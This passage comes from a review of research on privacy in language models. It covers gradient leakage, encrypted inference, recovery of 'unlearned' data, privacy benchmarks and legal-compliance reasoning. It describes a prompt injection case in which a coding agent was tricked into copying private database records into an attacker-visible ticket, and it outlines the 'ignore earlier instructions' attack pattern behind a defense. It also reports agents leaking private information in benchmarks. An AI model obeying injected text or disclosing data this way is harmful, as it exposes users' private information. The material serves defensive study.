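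How much these results matter also depends on which parameters are trained and on the batch size. Many organizations fine-tune only a small add-on called an adapter, and *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier attacks assumed training of the full model. Large batches used to offer some protection, but *SOMP* (2026) reports that it improves most on earlier attacks when passages are long and batches are larger.

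Clients can also be attackers, because each one receives the shared model, which may have memorized other clients' text. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) uses legal documents to study how one client can extract another's personal information from that model. Hiding the gradients from the server would not prevent this. DP-SGD addresses attacks by both the server and clients, and several of the attack papers recommend it, but it brings back the loss of utility.

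### Encrypted computation

There are two main ways to run a model on a prompt that nobody else can read. In secure multi-party computation, the user splits each number into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers. To hide the number 7, for instance, the user might send 52 to one server and −45 to another. The servers can add hidden numbers by adding their own pieces, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. None of them learns the prompt unless they pool their pieces. Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, which adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer. After a certain number of multiplications, the server must refresh the encrypted numbers by an expensive operation called bootstrapping. (The survey's reference for this is a mistake: it cites a computational linguistics paper on an unrelated technique of the same name.)

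Both methods handle addition and multiplication well, and most of a language model's work consists of these. The trouble comes from a few other operations. Softmax turns a list of scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by calculating

e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

which requires exponentials and a division. GeLU, a function inside the model's layers, multiplies x by the probability that a normally distributed variable is below x. Servers can only approximate these with long series of additions and multiplications, or use special protocols that need many more messages.

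One solution is to change the model by replacing Softmax and GeLU with simpler functions. This is faster but usually requires retraining. THE-X, an early system of this kind, lost more than 1% in accuracy on average, and it lacked provable security because the user's computer had to decrypt some intermediate results. *FESC* (2026) changes the model more radically, replacing the transformer, the design most language models use, with a state-space model. The other solution is to keep the model and improve the protocol, for example by fitting a separate polynomial to each part of the GeLU curve. Li and colleagues judge that this preserves the model's performance but is only modestly faster, and they recommend combining the two approaches.

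Speed is still the main obstacle to encrypted computation. In 2023, PUMA, a multi-party system by Dong and colleagues that the survey covers, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. For homomorphic encryption, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 544 seconds per token on one Nvidia H100 processor, after 4,630 seconds to process the prompt. That test used GPT-2 small, which is more than fifty times smaller than LLaMA-7B. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take over 16 hours, including the time to process the prompt.

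PUMA relies on several servers that must not collude, while Kanpak and Unat's system uses one server and lets the user stay offline until the answer is ready, so these two figures don't mean that the field has gone backward. Kanpak and Unat's optimizations also cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds. Homomorphic encryption can now handle larger models too. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, on a 128-token input with a single H100. Longer inputs quickly exceed one processor's memory, as *AEGIS* (2026) points out. Encrypted inference might suit a short, valuable calculation that can run overnight, but it is far too slow for a chatbot.

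### Unlearning

If someone asks a company to delete their data, the sure way to remove it from a model is to retrain the model without it, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result by adjusting the existing model. Most of them reverse ordinary training, raising the model's error on that data while keeping its behavior steady on a sample of other data.

The survey's short section on unlearning is mostly about removing harmful knowledge. It reports that Zhang and colleagues reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, from 82.6% to 7.7%. This improves safety, but it doesn't show that unlearning can delete a person's data, because a model that no longer explains how to make a weapon may still reveal someone's address.

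A study by Patil and colleagues (2023) is closer to the privacy question, though Li and colleagues discuss it in a separate section on extraction. Patil and colleagues edited a model's weights to delete specific facts, then tried to recover them by inspecting the model's internal layers or rephrasing the question. They also tested six defenses against these attacks. Li and colleagues describe this setup but don't report how often the attacks succeeded, which is what someone relying on deletion would most need to know.

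A newer study recovered private information that a model had supposedly unlearned. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained two models to memorize these details. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the data. After one of these, a model asked for the deleted postcodes produced only nonsense. But the method had made the correct characters the least likely ones, so the researchers could recover about 97% of the postcode information by picking the letter or digit with the lowest probability each time.

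The 97% needs some qualification, because it comes from a score that counts correct characters, and the test covered the postcodes of only five people, with four versions of each question. But the researchers had a good control. When they used the same trick on a model that had never seen the deleted postcodes, they recovered nothing beyond chance.

Another method trained the model to answer "I don't know". It seemed to work for birth years, with an error score of 82%, but the error fell to 3% when the researchers allowed the model to output only digits that could form a plausible year. Negative preference optimization resisted recovery better, though it removed less initially and still left traces of the postcodes. In general, the settings that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to the model's other abilities.

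These attacks require access to the model's probabilities for every token, so they mainly threaten models that anyone can download. Other attacks need only prompts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering "unlearned" knowledge by emphasizing certain key words in the question, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that succeeded by rephrasing or translating the question. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds that a model can often work out a deleted fact from related facts that it still knows. This could expose someone's employer or home town, but it shouldn't expose a random identification number, which can't be deduced from other facts. A company that has used one of these methods can say that its model no longer readily gives out a person's data, but it can't yet promise that the data is gone.

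## The open problems the survey names

### Doubts about the attacks

An attacker with access to more of a system can usually recover more from it, but Li and colleagues warn that a powerful attack isn't necessarily an important one. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect or alter a model's training, for example. Li and colleagues call the motives of some published attacks "dubious" and consider it unsound to assume, as some backdoor and prompt injection attacks do, that the attacker can change the victim's input. They think attacks on embeddings and gradients make sense only in a few settings, such as federated learning and vector databases, which store texts as embeddings so that programs can search them by meaning. They also doubt that attackers usually have an auxiliary dataset resembling the victim's data, an assumption that Li and Song's own inversion attack makes.

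Vector databases are no longer such a narrow setting. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes assistants that store embeddings of past conversations as memory, and others that search a company's documents by embedding. Inversion attacks now have many more targets. But someone who breaks into such a system may not need to invert anything, because a search tool has to return readable passages and so usually stores them too. A publicly accessible DeepSeek database that security researchers found in January 2025 held over a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. Inversion probably matters most when a company keeps its documents on its own systems and sends only the embeddings to an outside service.

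AI agents have weakened the authors' doubts about prompt injection much more, because agents routinely read text that strangers wrote. Mireshghallah and Li cite a case in which a malicious user tricked a coding agent with full access to a Supabase database into reading private data and copying it into a support ticket that the attacker could see. The attacker needed no auxiliary dataset and no access to the model. Agents haven't weakened the doubts about gradient leakage in the same way, since that attack still requires the victim to take part in joint training.

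### Measuring leakage by attack

Developers who use differential privacy usually report ε, which bounds the worst-case privacy loss. Li and colleagues would rather attack the model and report what the attacks recover. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *PrivLM-Bench* to do this. They fine-tuned models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on standard language tasks, with and without differential privacy (ε = 8), and ran three attacks on them. The first was likelihood-ratio membership inference, and the second was embedding inversion on text that users might submit later. For the third, they planted invented secrets in the training data and checked whether the model rated them as more likely than similar alternatives.

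The attacker could see the models' answers and internal representations. The researchers also gave the attacker 40% of each dataset and fine-tuned the models on the rest, so the attacker's data closely matched the models' training data. The table shows results for models fully fine-tuned on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model | Differential privacy | Accuracy on the task | Membership inference (AUC) | Embedding inversion (F1) |
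|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | No | 90.9% | 0.500 | 24.4% |
| BERT-large | Yes | 81.1% | 0.498 | 24.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | No | 93.4% | 0.611 | 20.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 84.3% | 0.502 | 22.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | No | 83.0% | 0.824 | 32.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | Yes | 55.6% | 0.533 | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that real attacks are much weaker than those defenders assume. Membership inference did no better than chance against unprotected BERT, despite the generous auxiliary data. However, their discussion of membership inference doesn't mention that the attack worked well on unprotected GPT-2 XL, where it identified 22.7% of members while falsely flagging 1% of non-members. The omission matters because GPT-2 XL was the largest model in this comparison and the closest in design to today's chatbots.

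Differential privacy stopped the attack on GPT-2 XL but left the model barely better than random guessing at its task. The results for RoBERTa were more favorable. Results with planted secrets were mixed, since full fine-tuning with differential privacy still revealed more of a secret as the number of copies grew.

Differential privacy hardly changed the inversion scores, as one would expect. Its noise protects the records used in fine-tuning but not the symptoms a patient types into the finished model. A developer who reports only ε could easily leave customers thinking that their inputs are protected too, so attack tests are a useful addition to ε.

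### Defending against prompt injection

Li and colleagues called defenses against prompt injection urgent because models were spreading into applications with plug-ins, and existing safety mechanisms failed against the newest attacks. A successful injection could spread disinformation or expose sensitive data. Most of the defenses they describe try to help the model distinguish its operator's instructions from everyone else's. A developer can repeat the original instruction as a reminder, mark where outside text begins and ends, or fine-tune the model to give approved instructions priority. In one proposal, the operator signs instructions with special tokens, and the model is trained to ignore any without the signature.

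Soon after the survey's second version appeared, Yulin Chen, Haoran Li, Yangqiu Song and co-authors adapted an attack technique into a defense. Attackers often write an order to ignore earlier instructions, followed by their own request. The defender adds a similar order after the untrusted text, followed by the user's real request. The researchers reported that this worked better than earlier defenses that require no training.

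These methods all fail if the model follows the wrong instruction anyway. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts the control outside the model. An ordinary program checks the requester's role, their relationship to the patient and the label on each document, then gives the model only what that person may see. The program never reads the wording of the request, so no phrasing can get a patient's psychiatric notes to a billing clerk. It would not stop an injected instruction from making the model misuse documents the requester is allowed to see, because it doesn't control what the model does with them.

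### Privacy that depends on context

Commercial products often remove names, places and similar items from a prompt before the model receives it. Li and colleagues explain why this filtering is too crude. If the filter removes every location, the user can't search for nearby restaurants. If a user invents a name and phone number for a character in a story, removing them spoils the request without protecting anyone. A filter can also pass every message in a long conversation as harmless, even though someone who read them together could work out personal facts about the user.

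The survey adds that people's ideas of privacy vary with social norms, religion, ethnicity and law, and it calls studies of these differences unexplored. Researchers were surveying people's views on information sharing well before 2023, so this is too strong as a general statement, but there was little such work on language models. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, have since asked 599 people to judge messages that AI agents wrote on a user's behalf. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information, so an agent that follows human judgment will still disappoint some people. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.558, usually considered moderate.

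Li and Song's group has approached the problem through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flowing as the norms of its context allow. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient.

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has epilepsy. She is both the sender and the subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the type of information is a diagnosis. The condition is that the doctor uses it to treat her and keeps it confidential. If the doctor tells a specialist who is also treating her, the sender and recipient change, but the flow still fits the norms of medicine. Telling her employer would violate those norms, though the diagnosis is the same. It would be acceptable if she had asked the doctor to do so,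 which changes only the condition. A filter that searches for diagnoses would treat all these cases alike.

Consent doesn't always determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) give the example that American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities, which some patients may dislike but which serves public health.

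### Taking the norms from law

To apply the theory, a program needs a set of norms, and the group takes these from legislation. Its first two projects, GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist (both 2024), used HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. GoldCoin generates cases from the law's provisions to test whether models reason correctly about them, and Privacy Checklist turns the law into a structured set of rules. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reuses material from both projects and adds the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and its AI Act. It has about 6,350 cases, and for each one a model must decide whether the law permits the flow of information, prohibits it or doesn't apply.

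Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, used these cases to train a model. They began with OpenThinker-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that already writes out its reasoning. They had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, reason through the training cases, and fine-tuned the small model on the answers that passed a check. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

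Average accuracy on the three laws rose 8.58 percentage points, from 79.71% to 88.29%. The 17.64-point gain in the abstract is measured against Qwen2.5-7B, the model from which OpenThinker was made. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 7.65 of the 8.58 points, so reinforcement learning added less than one. The HIPAA test set has only about 40 cases, so the gain on it, from 81.39% to 88.37%, comes to about three cases.

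Hu and colleagues define compliance formally. A set of flows F complies if, for every flow in it with subject s, sender s_d, recipient r and information type i, some condition p satisfies

p(s, s_d, r, i) = true

Taken literally, a single permission is enough, whatever other rules prohibit. Laws don't work that way, because exceptions override general rules.

*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by ranking the parts of a law. Whether the law applies comes first, followed by special conditions (such as those on children's data), ordinary provisions and general principles. The method needs no training. For the GDPR, it asks a model about each provision separately, allows "not sure" as an answer, and combines the answers by fixed rules. Allowing "not sure" matters because a short description often omits something decisive. For example, a user's consent to ChatGPT's terms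 looks valid until one learns that the user is a child under 13 in the EU.

| Model | Method | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Asked directly | 71.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ContextLens | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Asked directly | 84.0% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ContextLens | 86.3% | 80.9% |
| Context Reasoner | Trained on similar cases | 84.3% | 92.2% |

With ContextLens, GPT-4o-mini averaged 89.99% over the two laws, slightly better than Context Reasoner. Its whole advantage comes from the AI Act, where the test favors the method. The benchmark's authors made those cases by going through the possible answers to an official online questionnaire, the AI Act Compliance Checker, and using GPT-4o to write a story for each combination. ContextLens prompts the model with the questions from the same questionnaire and follows the same path to a verdict. On the GDPR, where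 it has no such help, it made most of the stronger models perform worse.

ContextLens also found that nearly every case lacked information that might affect the verdict, with about five or more unknown factors per case. Some of this is unavoidable, since no short description can address all 32 factors on its GDPR list. Still, it is a little suspicious that models get 92% of the GDPR cases right with this information missing. A model that always answered "prohibited" would score 76% on this test set. Models may get some of the rest right by recognizing the kind of document, because the prohibited GDPR cases are real legal cases, whereas the permitted ones are company privacy policies and synthetic stories. A test with permitted and prohibited cases from the same source would show how much this matters.

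A high accuracy score can also hide the errors that matter most to a hospital. Thornton and colleagues tested several models on 214 flows from the benchmark's HIPAA cases. The best setup was right 87.8% of the time, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

### Is legal compliance still contextual integrity?

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) object in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that researchers often reduce contextual integrity to obeying regulations and so lose what is distinctive about it. They rely largely on Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who criticized GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist by name. Both projects properly describe information flows, with all five elements, but use the law as the final test of whether a flow is appropriate. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate their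 privacy.

Nissenbaum's theory includes a further step that is missing from both projects. When a new practice breaks an established norm, one asks who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. These questions may show that the old norm should give way, which can't be determined by a program that only compares an information flow with a statute.

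The best reply is that a program can't apply norms until someone supplies them. Thornton and colleagues point out that an early formal version of the theory, which Nissenbaum co-wrote in 2006, expressed norms derived from legislation and took them as given. Law also has the advantage that legislators and courts are accountable for it, unlike a model's opinion or the judgments of a few annotators. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves accept that the framework can be useful for checking compliance, as long as researchers don't claim to be protecting privacy in Nissenbaum's full sense.

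This reply justifies the group's work as a way to check legal compliance, which is valuable in itself, but not as an answer to the survey's question about how people perceive privacy. Even HIPAA, which limits who may see a medical record, doesn't necessarily specify which nurse in a clinic should see which patient's file. Thornton and colleagues want an accountable person to decide that, and their evidence supports them. When they asked models to label the same 105 documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed, depending on the model and its settings.

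### Agents and the attention they get

Every email or post an agent writes involves such a decision about what to disclose. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately about 39% of the time and leading models leaked it in more than a quarter of agent interactions. Those models are now old. Tamber and colleagues found many leaks from newer ones, but they deliberately kept only scenarios in which agents leaked, so their data can't show how often current models leak.

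Hussain and colleagues studied information that concerns several people, such as a group photo or a shared calendar. Six of the eight open models they tested recognized more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person. Seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% when asked whether sharing was appropriate. The correct answer to that last question was always "no", so a model that answered "no" every time would have scored 100%. The test also asked models about situations instead of letting them act, and earlier work found that good answers don't reliably predict good behavior.

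Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li argue that researchers have neglected these risks because they focus too much on memorization. They used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 43.6% with exposure of users' conversations through the provider, a category that includes work on encryption and federated learning. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring personal facts, 2.0% with leaks through agents and other systems that handle outside data, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public information about someone. All four general defenses in Li and Song's survey fall into the first two categories.

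The imbalance is real, but the percentages exaggerate it. Most of the decade had passed before agents were in wide use, and the count covers deep learning in general, not just language models. It also puts model theft under training data leakage, although stealing a model doesn't necessarily reveal anyone's data. Mireshghallah and Li did not measure how much harm each kind of leak causes, so they haven't shown that researchers have their priorities wrong. Their argument about pre-training data is good, because membership inference is so weak there, and they accept that memorization is a real danger in fine-tuning.
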